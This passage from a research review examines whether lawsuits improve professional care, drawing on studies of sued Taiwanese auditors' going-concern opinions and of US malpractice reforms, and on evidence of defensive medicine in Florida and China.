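A lawsuit directly affects only a few people, unlike a change in the law, and those people may learn from it as well as suffer. An auditor who has spent years defending one failed audit probably knows in detail what went wrong. Whether that auditor's later work improves is a question of specific deterrence, and Chang describes three answers from earlier research.

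Under the learning hypothesis, a failure lowers an audit firm's opinion of its staff or procedures, and the firm responds with training or better controls. Under the conservatism hypothesis, the auditor does whatever makes another suit less likely or less costly, such as issuing more warnings. Under the persistence hypothesis, which Chang calls contagion, the errors continue because the auditor dismisses the failure as a one-off or because the weaknesses behind it remain. Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni (2015), whom Chang cites, had already found some support for persistence. Among auditors of private companies in Sweden, partners who had made either kind of going-concern error tended to make the same kind again.

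Checking going-concern opinions against later bankruptcies can separate the three.

| Hypothesis | Misses after a suit | False alarms after a suit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Fewer | No more than before |
| Conservatism | Fewer | More |
| Persistence | No fewer | No fewer |

### Taiwan's signing accountants

Because Taiwan's signing accountants are personally liable, Chang could follow individuals, whereas American researchers can follow only firms and their local offices. Suits against accountants are fairly new in Taiwan, which had only one between 1962, when its securities market opened, and 1997. After a string of corporate failures in 1998, a public-interest body began suing on behalf of groups of investors, and its successor, the Securities and Futures Investors Protection Center, now brings nearly all such cases. It needs at least 20 investors to join, and it usually waits for a criminal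 indictment, a judgment or other specific evidence of wrongdoing. By August 2024 it had closed 40 cases over false accounts or share prospectuses, 31 of which named accountants and their firms.

Chang read the judgments by hand to identify the accountants, then examined their audits of financially distressed companies between 1999 and 2023. A company counted as distressed if it made a loss, used up cash in its operations, was short of working capital or had accumulated losses. Chang left out the companies that the suits were about, so the failed audits do not worsen the figures from before the suits. Overall, auditors gave false alarms for 3 percent of the companies that survived the following year and missed 57 percent of those that failed, but these rates varied with who signed the audit.

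| Signing accountants | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Never sued | 2.4% of 15,498 | 59% of 104 |
| Before a suit | 3.5% of 7,655 | 59% of 100 |
| After a suit | 3.1% of 4,735 | 41% of 29 |

Chang then adjusted for the company's finances, size and age, for the accountant's experience and workload, and for the year and industry. The fall in misses after a suit was statistically significant (p = 0.025, so a gap this large would appear about one time in forty if suits made no difference), but the change in false alarms was not (p = 0.812). Chang interprets this as learning about misses but persistence in false alarms, because accountants who were later sued had given more false alarms than their colleagues before the suit and continued to do so afterward.

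The number of false alarms is good evidence that auditors did not just become more conservative. Suppose an auditor's suspicion follows a bell curve, with the same spread for companies that will fail and companies that will survive, but a higher average for those that will fail. If auditors had started from the "before" figures and only lowered their threshold until misses fell from 59 to 41 percent, they would have given false alarms to nearly 9 percent of survivors. That would have meant about 400 false alarms in the last row of the table, but there were about 150. So if misses really fell by that much, auditors must have become better at recognising which companies were in danger.

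### Twenty-nine failing companies

The size of the drop in misses is much less certain. Accountants who had already been sued audited only 29 of the failing companies (12 percent), and they warned about 17 of them. At their earlier rate they would have warned about 12, so the whole improvement is five companies. Without the adjustments, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

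The adjusted estimate also looks too large. In the raw figures, the odds of a warning to a failing company roughly double after a suit. In Chang's model, they rise more than eightyfold. Some of that gap is normal, because the model compares companies that are alike in every measured respect, which usually makes differences look larger. But the model also fits 17 variables, plus separate terms for years and industries, to only 233 cases of failure. Estimates based on so many variables and so few cases can be unstable, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

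Taiwan's auditors also warned about failing companies more often as time went on. In 1999 and 2000, after the Asian financial crisis, they warned about only 23 of 84 such companies, or 27 percent, compared with 52 percent from 2001 onwards. Audits that follow a suit tend to come later in the period, so they would look better even if the suits had no effect. Chang's model includes a term for each year, which should account for most of this, and dropping 1999 and 2000 did not materially change the result. Chang also split the sample at five dates when Taiwan's legal environment changed, and got similar results wherever there were enough cases to test. These splits are only mildly reassuring because each one divides an already tiny group of post-suit failures.

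Some accountants stopped auditing public companies after a suit. If the weakest left, those who remained would look better as a group even if no individual had improved. Chang repeated the analysis using only defendants who continued to sign audits. This removed five failing companies and left the result intact. Suits also came on average about 25 months after the last period of misreporting, and a worried accountant may already have changed habits by then. Leaving out the two years before each suit did not materially change the result either.

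The accountants may have improved for some other reason. A suit by the investors' center often follows a criminal case and a public scandal, and the accountant's firm may also have intervened. Chang warns that the results may not apply to minor suits, since the center takes cases in which many investors were harmed. Ahn and Jensen (2018), whom Chang cites, found that when an audit office's rate of either going-concern error rose, that same rate tended to fall later. The offices may have been correcting themselves without being sued, but an unusually bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one.

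### What the accountants may have learned from

The samples are too small to show whether accountants learn more from some kinds of suit than others. Chang concludes that the fall in misses came mainly from accountants whose disputed client had gone bankrupt. This is plausible, since they had seen a company fail up close, but the adjusted estimates for accountants with and without that experience are almost identical (3.74 and 3.85 on the model's scale). The first is slightly more precise because it rests on 19 failing companies rather than 10. Accountants who settled also improved about as much as those who fought the case.

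The effect of winning is based on far more observations, because it concerns false alarms. Most accountants who went to judgment won in the district court. While their cases were pending, they gave false alarms more often than accountants who had never been sued. After a win, their adjusted rate fell to roughly the same level as that of the accountants who had never been sued. Chang interprets this as a sign that winning gave them the confidence not to warn companies that would survive. If so, pending cases had made them more conservative after all, though too little to show in the overall figures. The rate also fell after a loss, by a similar amount, to one false alarm among 272 surviving companies, but Chang could not distinguish this drop from chance after the adjustments.

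Misses also fell across whole firms. A firm's accountants warned about 31 percent of failing clients before its first suit and about 46 percent afterwards, with no significant change in false alarms. Chang suggests that firms had repaired their quality controls, which would mean that one partner's lawsuit improves the work of colleagues. However, firms that were sued at some point audited 93 percent of the surviving companies. That left few firms for comparison, so it is hard to separate the effect of a first suit from the general improvement after 2000.

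### Fewer errors in the accounts of sued firms

American research has more cases to study because it looks at errors in accounts, which are much more common than bankruptcies. In *Accounting misstatements following lawsuits against auditors* (2014), Lennox and Li found that clients' accounts contained misstatements significantly less often after a lawsuit against their audit firm. Misstatements became more common after periods without a lawsuit, perhaps because firms relaxed when nobody was challenging them. The link was stronger in the local offices that had carried out the disputed audits than in the same firms' other offices.

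This last comparison is useful because all the offices of a firm share its name, its insurance and its losses. If money alone drove the improvement, it would probably be spread fairly evenly across the offices. The accused office has more to learn from the case, but its partners also have more reason to fear for their careers, so either learning or fear could explain the pattern.

Schmidt's (2010) doctoral dissertation at Texas A&M University, *Financial statement misstatements, auditor litigation, and subsequent auditor behavior*, also followed sued offices. According to Chang's review, their clients later reported smaller abnormal accruals of the kind that raise profits, and the auditors took longer to issue their reports. The delay is one of the few signs of effort in this research, since a longer audit may well be more thorough, though the auditors could also have spent the extra days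 arguing with the client or getting approval from head office. The change in accruals looks more like caution, because an auditor who only holds profits down is guarding against the overstatements that bring lawsuits. This is why Chang treats Schmidt as the source of the conservatism hypothesis.

Sued offices may also have safer clients afterward. *Auditor Litigation, Audit Office Pricing, and Client Acceptance*, a paper presented at an American auditing conference in 2015, found that offices raised their fees after a suit, both for the client involved and for others. They also took on fewer new clients, and these were less likely than existing clients to come from industries with a high risk of litigation. Safer clients probably have fewer errors in their accounts before the audit, so misstatements could fall even if the auditing did not improve.

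This explanation weakens the Taiwanese result less, because the miss rate there is calculated only among clients that failed. Turning away risky companies reduces the number of failures an accountant faces, but does not by itself make the remaining failures easier to spot. It might do so if the companies turned away were the borderline cases.

Investors also choose whom to sue. An analysis in the Journal of Accountancy covered 655 American public companies that went bankrupt between 1972 and 1992, and found that the auditors were sued in slightly under 20 percent of cases. The companies in those cases had median assets of $244 million, compared with $39 million where nobody had sued over the accounts. In a large sample of lawsuits over companies' accounts, Lennox and Li's *When Are Audit Firms Sued for Financial Reporting Failures* (2020) found that auditors were not significantly more or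 less likely to be among the defendants if the company had restated its accounts, but that their likelihood of being sued depended strongly on the kind of accounting error alleged.

If suits depend more on the client's size and the type of error than on how bad the audit was, then sued auditors were not unusually careless beforehand, and their later improvement is less likely to be a return to normal. The Taiwanese figures support this, since future defendants missed no more failures than their colleagues. But auditors can learn little from a suit that has little to do with the quality of their audit.

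In the United States, the regulator's inspections make it harder still to attribute auditors' improvement to the suits. Published inspection reports that criticise a firm's audits lead to more suits against it, as the University of Kansas reported in *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020). When a client has gone bankrupt, lawyers think they have a stronger case if inspectors had already found deficiencies in the firm's work. The same criticism might therefore both lead to a suit against a firm and prompt it to improve.

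### Auditors who were not sued

Few auditors are ever sued, so suits could do far more good if they also made other auditors more careful. This would be general deterrence caused by an actual case instead of a change in the law.

*Post-litigation reporting conservatism* (Heflin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens after shareholders sue a company, whether or not they also sue its auditor. The researchers measured how much more quickly bad news entered the accounts than good news. This gap widened for up to three years in the sued companies but, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, barely changed in similar companies that had not been sued. However, it did widen in companies that had not been sued but used the same audit office as a sued company. As a check, the researchers assigned false lawsuit dates to the sued companies and did not find the effect.

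Because of the shared office, the effect probably spread through the auditor, but it was an increase in caution, not necessarily an improvement in auditing. This caution, called conservatism, means setting a lower threshold for recording bad news than good news, so bad news is recorded sooner. Heflin and colleagues cite research in which it made reported profits less informative. The American body that sets accounting standards dropped conservatism as a goal in 2010 because it conflicts with neutrality, but companies continued to become more conservative after lawsuits.

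*Auditor Litigation*, a 2019 working paper by Cao, Fan and colleagues, examines audit firms whose rivals had been sued. Misstatements became significantly less common in these firms' audits of companies in the same industry as the lawsuit, and the result held in a difference-in-differences comparison. The firms also charged higher fees and issued more going-concern opinions. The decline in misstatements contrasts with earlier research, which found that they spread from one company to another.

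Cao and colleagues found no such effect among auditors in the same region. Auditors in one region share courts, local news and professional gossip, so a general fear of lawsuits ought to spread among them. Within an industry, auditors face similar accounting problems, and a suit over how a software company booked its sales shows every auditor of software companies where to look. The lack of a regional effect therefore fits learning somewhat better than fear, although lawyers who have won such a case may look for similar ones in the same industry, which would give auditors there more to fear. A scandal can also draw regulators' attention to an industry and make its companies more careful with their accounts, in which case the auditors would be responsible for only part of the improvement.

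## Does malpractice liability make medical care safer?

Liability is easier to study in medicine than in auditing, because injuries caused by hospital care are much more common than audit failures and American states have changed their malpractice laws often enough to allow many before-and-after comparisons. Most studies have found that weaker liability did patients little measurable harm. A few careful studies found otherwise, and these often examined a different feature of liability or a different kind of harm.

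### How a claim works and what a cap removes

An injured patient usually sues the doctor, the hospital or both, and has to prove that substandard care caused the injury. About 31 percent of American doctors have been sued for malpractice, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio, and more than 70 percent of these suits end without a payment. Insurance nearly always covers any payment, but *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) points out that payments are also recorded in a federal database that hospitals can search. Settlements come six years after the injury on average.

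A patient who wins can recover economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and damages for pain and suffering. Suppose a jury awards $400,000 for economic losses and $600,000 for pain and suffering. With a $250,000 cap on pain and suffering, the patient receives $650,000 instead of $1 million. A lawyer working for a third of the award would earn about $217,000 instead of $333,000, and might decline a case that is expensive to prepare. Pain and suffering makes up more than half of a typical malpractice award, according to *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014). California had a $250,000 cap for decades but has been raising it since 2023, and the cap will reach $750,000 in 2033 for cases in which the patient survived, according to *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit*.

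A damages cap makes a good natural experiment if legislators adopted it for reasons unrelated to trends in hospital safety. Many states passed reforms in the mid-1970s, the 1980s and the early 2000s, when claims, payouts or insurance premiums had risen sharply. The timing probably had more to do with insurance than with changes in care. Currie and MacLeod add that most of the changes they studied, from 1989 to 2001, applied to all injury suits, not just malpractice. Courts also struck down some reforms as unconstitutional, including whole packages in Illinois and Ohio two years after they passed. The judges were not responding to local trends in medicine.

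Damage caps can test deterrence only if they reduce the pressure on doctors, and they usually seem to. Among studies that followed changes in the law over time, Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings of lower malpractice risk after caps or general reforms, three null results and no increases. Repealing a cap may be a better test than introducing one. The American Medical Association's *With noneconomic-damage caps lifted, medical liability rates jump* describes research in which repeals had much larger effects than new caps, though the association campaigns for malpractice reform.

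### What two large reviews found

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, the review by Mello and colleagues, covers 37 studies published between 1990 and 2019. Some of the studies appear in more than one row of this table.

| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability risk | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
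| Outcomes of childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety indicators | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues conclude that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care. They could not combine the results into one estimate because the study designs differed too much, so a small, noisy study counts as much as a large, precise one. About four in ten studies found a link with liability in childbirth and on the other measures, compared with one in four for deaths outside obstetrics. Many of those links were weak or appeared only in some analyses, and a few will appear by chance when researchers run enough analyses.

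According to the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022), only 18 of the 37 studies examined changes in the law. Sage and Underhill suspect that pooling these with studies of claims and insurance premiums may have biased the review towards finding no effect.

In a January 2026 review focused on changes in the law, Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering do not generally worsen patients' outcomes. They also find that doctors provided less of some kinds of treatment after caps took effect, and infer that some of the earlier treatment was defensive. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review. Hospitals are often defendants and benefit from caps, so it makes sense to check the conclusion against the individual results.

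Outside obstetrics, the review lists eight results on caps from studies that followed changes over time. Four are null, two show better outcomes and two show worse. Both improvements are in non-traffic accidental deaths across the whole population, which depend on much besides medical care. The two worse results are for deaths from medical or surgical complications and for non-fatal injuries in hospital, which reflect the quality of care much more directly. "Not generally" fairly describes the count, but the evidence of harm comes from the more relevant measures.

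### More injuries after caps in five states

Zabinski and Black provide the best evidence that liability protects hospital patients. An early version of their study examined five states that introduced caps on damages: Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. According to Engstrom's review for Jotwell, preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15 percent after the caps, relative to states without new ones. In the version published in 2022, Zabinski and Black again found more of certain non-fatal injuries after caps, but no detectable change in deaths.

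Black told Relias Media that injuries began to increase soon after a state passed its reform and kept rising steadily. This would make sense if hospitals gradually did less safety work. A hospital is unlikely to stop its infection checks as soon as a reform passes, but it might leave a safety nurse's job unfilled the next year. However, any other slow change that affected these five states would produce much the same pattern. Frakes and Jena tracked their measures of quality year by year after caps and found no substantial decline, although they measured different injuries.

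The increase included mistakes that often lead to suits, such as leaving an object inside a patient during surgery, and some that rarely do, such as bloodstream infections from a tube in a large vein. If doctors were weighing the risk of a suit case by case, the second kind should hardly have changed. Either hospitals became less careful in general, or something besides the law caused the increase.

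Hospitals may also have become more willing to record injuries. Engstrom notes that many experts think liability discourages staff from disclosing errors. If a cap made staff less afraid to disclose them, recorded injuries could rise even if actual injuries did not, and hospital billing records would not show which had happened. Deaths did not visibly rise, which fits this explanation but also fits Zabinski and Black's view that the additional mistakes were usually too minor to kill anyone. Engstrom finds the result somewhat surprising in any case, because insurance and the rarity of claims shield doctors from most of the cost of their mistakes.

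### Soldiers who cannot sue

A cap leaves much of the threat of a suit in place. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied active-duty American service members, who cannot sue at all over negligent care in a military hospital. Their spouses and children can sue over care in the same hospital, and service members can sue over care in a civilian one.

Service members and their families differ in age and health, so a simple comparison between them would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which shifted both groups towards civilian care. Family members could already sue, but service members gained that right only after the move. The researchers could use difference-in-differences, attributing any larger rise in spending on service members than on family members to the right to sue.

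Frakes and Gruber found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from suits reduces spending on hospital inpatients by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the difference seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the research. Their later work on births in the military system, which Courtemanche and Garuccio cite, found no detectable effect of immunity on complications, injuries to mothers or babies, or infant deaths.

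These results suggest that the right to sue had little effect on how carefully doctors treated individual patients. They are less informative about hospitals as organisations. A military hospital also treats families who can sue, and it cannot run one infection-control programme for them and another for soldiers, who cannot. It therefore has a legal reason to keep any precaution that protects everyone. A damage cap reduces what every patient in a state can recover, so a hospital faces less liability if it cuts back on safety for all of them. The findings of Frakes and Gruber could therefore be consistent with those of Zabinski and Black. Soldiers are also mostly young and fit, and serious harm is rare enough among them that a small increase would be hard to detect.

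### When courts demand better care

Courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do. A doctor who falls behind colleagues therefore risks liability, but the law puts little pressure on a profession whose usual practice is poor. Frakes and Jena argue that this is why the size of awards has so little effect on quality.

In their model, doctors decide whether to take a precaution that costs them C. A patient's illness has severity s, between 0 and 1, and the precaution is worth B(s), which is higher for sicker patients. Doctors underestimate this value as B\*(s). They take the precaution when B\*(s) is greater than C, although they should take it whenever B(s) is greater than C.

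Suppose the precaution costs $500 and is worth $1,000 × s, where s is the patient's score on the severity scale, but doctors believe it is worth only $625 × s. They will take it for patients who score above 0.8, when they should take it for everyone above 0.5. If the law requires only customary care, a doctor who omits the precaution for a patient at 0.6 has met the standard, so the size of awards makes no difference. Doctors may do slightly more than is customary in case a court misjudges the custom, and a cap on awards can reduce only this extra care.

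Now suppose courts start to require the precaution for every patient above 0.5. For the patient at 0.6, the doctor thinks it is worth $375, so taking it seems to waste $125. But a doctor who omits it could owe the patient $600 for the lost benefit, and so will take it. Taking it would still be cheaper if a cap halved the damages to $300. In this example, the standard matters far more than the size of the award.

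Frakes and Jena could test this idea because many states once judged doctors by local practices. Most of those states switched to a national standard in the second half of the twentieth century, including about 14 during the study period. The switch raised what the law expected of doctors in states where care had been worse than average and lowered it where care had been better. The hospital records run from 1979 to 2005. Every figure in this table is a percentage change, and a minus sign means better care.

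| Measure | After a damage cap | Highest change within the 95% confidence interval for caps | After a national standard, where care had been worse | After a national standard, where care had been better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | +0.8 | +6.6 | −7.6 | +5.2 |
| Avoidable admissions | +0.3 | +4.9 | −47.4 | −1.4 |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2 | +5.7 | −12.6 | −4.3 |
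| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2 | +6.9 | −40.3 | +11 |

Caps made almost no difference, and cancer screening, which Frakes and Jena measured from surveys, hardly changed either. Care improved a great deal in states where the national standard required more of doctors. In states where it required less, two of the four measures got worse, but by less than they had improved in the other states. In the published article, Frakes and Jena (2016) write more cautiously that quality "may improve" when the law expects more of doctors. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe the reform as raising the standard required to show malpractice, which could sound as if suits had become harder to win, but the law required more of doctors in the states where care improved.

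States that start far below average often drift back towards it, but that probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the gap began to close only after the rule changed. Some of the estimates still look too large. When Frakes and Jena allowed for other differences between states and for each state's own trend, the estimated fall in avoidable admissions shrank from 47 to 22 percent. Even 22 percent is a large effect for a rule that many doctors could not have described, and the evidence comes from only about 14 states, split between better and worse ones. Frakes and Jena also acknowledge that doctors may have learned from the new standard what good care was, in which case fear of a suit was only part of the reason they improved.

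### When each defendant pays for its own share

Suppose a court finds an obstetrician 70 percent responsible for a birth injury that caused $1 million of harm, and the hospital 30 percent responsible because a nurse also made a mistake. Under joint and several liability, the traditional rule that the 1995 Reform Act relaxed for auditors, the patient can collect the full $1 million from the hospital, which then has to recover $700,000 from the doctor. Many states have relaxed the rule too. Under the reforms that Currie and MacLeod studied, a defendant can owe the full amount only if it bears at least half of the blame, so the hospital would owe $300,000 and the patient would have to pursue the doctor for the rest.

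Currie and MacLeod write the doctor's expected liability as

λ × (cost of the doctor's own errors) + (1 − λ) × (cost of the hospital's errors)

where λ is higher if doctors pay mostly for their own mistakes. Suppose each kind of error has an expected cost of $10,000 a year. The doctor's total is $10,000 whatever the value of λ. But if more care would halve the doctor's own errors, it saves the doctor $3,000 when λ is 0.6 and $4,500 when λ is 0.9. The reform can therefore give doctors more reason to be careful even if their total liability is no higher to begin with.

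Currie and MacLeod tested whether malpractice liability makes care safer, using a 10 percent sample of births from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their laws. After reforms of joint liability, preventable complications such as excessive bleeding fell by 13 percent and caesarean sections by about 7 percent. After caps on damages for pain and suffering, complications rose by 6 percent and caesareans by about 5 percent. The rise in caesareans after caps suggests that doctors don't perform them mainly to avoid suits. Doctors earn roughly twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery, and fear of a suit may have kept some doctors from performing more of them. None of the reforms affected the Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's health.

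Complications that doctors can't prevent, such as a breech birth, did not change, so changes in mothers' health or general record-keeping are less likely to explain the results. Doctors might also record a complication to justify a caesarean, so Currie and MacLeod looked separately at births without a caesarean and found the same pattern.

They also examined what happened just before the law changed. A new reform covers only later injuries, but a court ruling that strikes one down also affects cases already under way. Doctors who expect such a ruling therefore have a reason to adjust early. Preventable complications increased in the year before courts struck down joint-liability reforms, but nothing changed in the year before new reforms began. The check is clever, but it assumes that doctors can foresee constitutional rulings.

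The benefits of joint-liability reform held up when Currie and MacLeod left out any one of the large states. The harm from caps was less certain without Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. Frakes and Jena note that most states with caps had adopted them in the 1980s, so research on the 1990s has few new caps to study. Other researchers have linked joint-liability reform to safer births. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results showing better obstetric outcomes, three null results and none showing harm. In their introduction, they also credit the reform with better care outside obstetrics, but they list no such results in their tables.

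### Why the results differ

Damage caps and military immunity change how much a doctor or hospital stands to lose from a suit. A national standard changes what counts as negligence, and joint-liability reform changes whose negligence a defendant pays for. The larger improvements followed national standards and joint-liability reform. This makes sense for doctors whose insurers pay the damages, because halving an award makes little difference to them, while a new definition of negligence can expose them to a suit over a decision that used to be legally safe. But the evidence on national standards is still rather limited, and the evidence on joint liability comes almost entirely from childbirth.

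Researchers who count deaths are also unlikely to detect modest changes in care. Suppose poor care caused one in twenty of the deaths in Frakes and Jena's data, and a cap increased deaths from poor care by 15 percent. Total deaths would rise by only 0.75 percent. Frakes and Jena could easily have missed a rise that small, since their estimate is compatible with a rise of up to 6.6 percent. Most of the null results on mortality in Mello and colleagues' review probably have the same weakness.

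Some findings that seem to conflict are compatible. Currie and MacLeod's estimate that caps increased preventable complications of delivery by 6 percent falls just within Frakes and Jena's confidence interval, which runs up to 6.9 percent. Zabinski and Black's estimate of a 10 to 15 percent increase would fall outside it, but they counted a wide range of hospital injuries, while Frakes and Jena's patient safety measures covered only childbirth.

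Caps can also help patients in ways that offset less careful treatment. Courtemanche and Garuccio find that caps increase the number of doctors in at least some places, which could make it easier to get care. A study of a whole state's health might then find no change even if each doctor had become a little less careful. This is less of a problem for Frakes and Jena, who adjusted for the number of doctors in each state.

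Frakes and Jena's null result is precise for caps but much less precise for liability as a whole, because caps remove only part of an award. They also measured each cap by how much it would cut the average award, and used this to estimate the effect of eliminating awards entirely. The confidence intervals included increases of up to 17 percent in deaths and 33 percent in injuries to mothers during childbirth. There is good evidence that an ordinary cap does not greatly harm patients, but this does not show that abolishing malpractice awards would have as little effect.

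## When does liability produce caution instead of care?

A patient whose tumour is missed may sue the radiologist, but one whose suspicious scan turns out to be harmless is usually too relieved to sue. *Malpractice in Radiology* cites an American count in which errors of diagnosis, mainly failures to diagnose, led to 14.83 claims per 1,000 years of radiologists' work.

False alarms also tend to stay hidden, while a miss is discovered once the answer is known, so it looks more obvious than it was. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites research by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) in which people who knew about a bad outcome thought it had been more likely beforehand and judged the earlier conduct more harshly.

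The formula that Gu and colleagues used for going-concern opinions sets a reviewer's threshold for raising an alarm at the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of that loss and the expected loss from a miss. Suppose a patient loses the equivalent of $1,000 in money and worry from an unnecessary scan, and $19,000 from a missed fracture. Patients do best if the doctor scans everyone with more than a 5 percent chance of a fracture. But the doctor loses only $50 in time and embarrassment from a false alarm, and expects to lose $4,950 from a miss. She therefore scans everyone with more than a 1 percent chance, including many patients who would be better off without a scan.

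The doctor's threshold depends on the ratio of the penalties for a miss and a false alarm, and it would return to 5 percent if each false alarm cost her about $260. If both penalties then doubled, the threshold would stay the same, but her reward for being more accurate would double. Doubling only the penalty for a miss would also reward accuracy, but it would lower the threshold, and ordering another scan is easier than thinking harder. The patient or an insurer pays for the scan, while extra care takes the doctor's own time.

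### Extra tests and refused patients

*How Do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* (Carroll, Cutler and Jena, 2021) explains that researchers call extra tests and treatment "positive" defensive medicine, and seeing fewer patients "negative" defensive medicine. The models it reviews predict that doctors will provide extra care when that care is unlikely to hurt anyone, as with most diagnostic tests, and avoid cases where treatment is risky. A doctor may do both, by testing most patients more and turning away the most dangerous cases. Auditors can similarly add a warning or decline a client, and the Big 4 seem to have declined some risky companies before StoneRidge.

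An unnecessary blood test wastes money, but the patient still gets treated. Refusing to treat someone can do more harm, because the patients that doctors most want to avoid for fear of being sued are often the sickest, and the hospital may have no record of them.

In Cheung and Wang's model, a doctor who always chooses the best available treatment might still want fewer treatments to choose from, because she expects others to compare her results with the best she could have achieved had she known the diagnosis. In their example, a patient is equally likely to have either of two types of an illness, and a test shifts the odds to 60–40 toward one type. The table gives the benefit of each treatment.

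| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

If the doctor offers only the established and standard treatments, she follows the test and achieves an average benefit of 6. Perfect knowledge would have achieved 8, so critics can point to a gap of 2. If she also offers the experimental treatment, her average rises to 6.5, but the perfect result rises to 10 and the gap grows to 3.5. Her patients gain 0.5, but she faces 1.5 more criticism. If she gives criticism more than a third of the weight she gives to patients' benefit, she will leave the experimental treatment out. Anyone who checks her choice among the remaining treatments will find no fault with it.

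The model is theoretical and uses no data on real doctors. In it, full immunity reduces the incentive for needless testing, which fits the lower spending on soldiers who could not sue. A reform that protected only doctors who follow an approved guideline might instead replace excessive testing with excessive standardisation.

### What doctors do after a claim

Carroll and colleagues (revised 2024) used records of patients discharged between 2005 and 2013 to follow emergency doctors in Florida. They compared 295 accused doctors with 414 similar colleagues, from two years before each claim to two years after it. The timing of a claim is close to random for the doctor, because claims arrive about 15 months after the injury on average and fewer than 2 percent of patients harmed by negligence pursue one.

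After a malpractice allegation, emergency doctors handled 9 percent fewer discharges than their peers, or about 75 fewer per quarter, according to NBER's *Malpractice Allegations Alter Practice Patterns of Emergency Department Doctors* (2021). Each discharge cost 5 percent more, and the doctors ordered more laboratory tests and scans. They were more likely to leave the hospital where the alleged mistake had happened, but no more likely to give up emergency work in the state. They seemed to cut back on work in general rather than avoid complicated cases.

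The doctors spent more on all their patients. If they had been correcting a particular mistake, the extra care should have gone mainly to patients like the one who complained. The extra scans were not limited to those that other researchers consider valuable in an emergency department. Doctors with several accusations reacted no more strongly than those with one, which is hard to explain if the claims mostly revealed a few bad practitioners. Carroll and colleagues consider these results consistent with defensive medicine but not proof of it, because they could not assess the value of all the extra care.

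The fall in discharges is also hard to interpret. The doctors may have worked fewer shifts or spent longer with each patient. More time per patient would suggest diligence, but researchers could not observe it. The records also leave out patients admitted to the same hospital, so a doctor who admitted more people would appear to see fewer.

Doctors reacted similarly whether or not the patient eventually received money. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the costs of a claim that insurance doesn't cover matter more than the payment. That is plausible, but the average claim took more than two years to resolve, so many doctors were reacting before they knew the outcome. The Florida records also probably leave out the weakest accusations, because they omit claims that ended without payment and cost the insurer less than $5,000 to investigate, unless a court had approved a settlement.

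Taiwan's signing accountants seem to have learned more from being sued than Florida doctors have, perhaps because Taiwan's investors' center usually waits for specific evidence of wrongdoing before suing. A Florida doctor can face a claim even after providing good care, and learns nothing about medicine from it.

Carlson and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency Physician Practice Changes After Being Named in a Malpractice Claim*, found a much weaker reaction. They compared 65 emergency doctors named in claims with 140 colleagues in the same departments, across 11 states. The data covered roughly 1.7 million visits, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. After a claim, the named doctors did not significantly change how many patients they admitted, how much care they gave per visit or how quickly they worked.

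Carlson and colleagues had so few accused doctors that they could have missed a rise of 5 percent. Their comparison group may also have reacted, since news of a claim travels quickly within a department, which would hide some of the effect. Carroll and colleagues add that the research did not examine whether doctors reduced their total workload. But the steady admission rate makes it less likely that the Florida doctors were merely admitting patients they would once have sent home.

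In the 11 states, the accused doctors' patient satisfaction scores did rise, by 6.5 percentile ranks relative to their colleagues' scores, and by 10.5 among doctors accused of failing to diagnose something. The doctors may have been listening more carefully, which would help with diagnosis, or only trying to be liked by patients who might otherwise sue.

Obstetricians seem to have delivered slightly fewer babies after malpractice claims. *Obstetrician malpractice claims lead to small reduction in inpatient deliveries*, a US government summary, describes Gilbert Gimm's study of 1.2 million hospital births in Florida between 1992 and 2000. Three years after a claim closed, doctors delivered six fewer babies a year, or 14 fewer if the award had been $250,000 or more. They did not perform more caesareans, which carry risks of their own and so make a poorer defence than blood tests. The decline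 may have been partly the patients' choice, because pregnant women, unlike emergency patients, can avoid a doctor with a bad reputation. Other obstetricians took on the births, so access to care did not suffer.

The same thing probably happened in Florida's emergency departments. Other doctors treated the patients whom accused doctors no longer saw, and Carroll and colleagues estimate that all the accusations together raised emergency spending by only about 1 percent.

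### Frightened hospitals in China

Researchers have found clearer signs in China of doctors refusing patients. *Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025) matched lawsuits in one city with health insurance claims. After a suit, doctors turned away high-risk patients, operated less, and ordered more diagnostic tests and traditional Chinese medicine. Patients' outcomes did not improve. The changes in treatment spread to departments that the suit had not named, and faded within ten weeks.

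Doctors reacted similarly whether their hospital won or lost the lawsuit, and far more strongly after a violent but non-fatal attack on a colleague. An attack doesn't teach doctors how to treat patients better, so the resemblance suggests that fear drove the response to lawsuits too. Departments doing similar clinical work to the one in the suit did react more, which could be a sign of learning. But clinical lessons should last longer than ten weeks, and Fang and colleagues think the suit was more vivid to those doctors.

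*Impact of Medical Litigation on Diagnostic Tests in Hospitals* (Kim and Li, 2024) reports that after suits against hospitals in Shenzhen, the number of MRI scans that found nothing rose by 36 percent, while the number that found something did not change significantly. This is consistent with doctors lowering their threshold for ordering a scan, so that the additional patients they scanned were mostly healthy.

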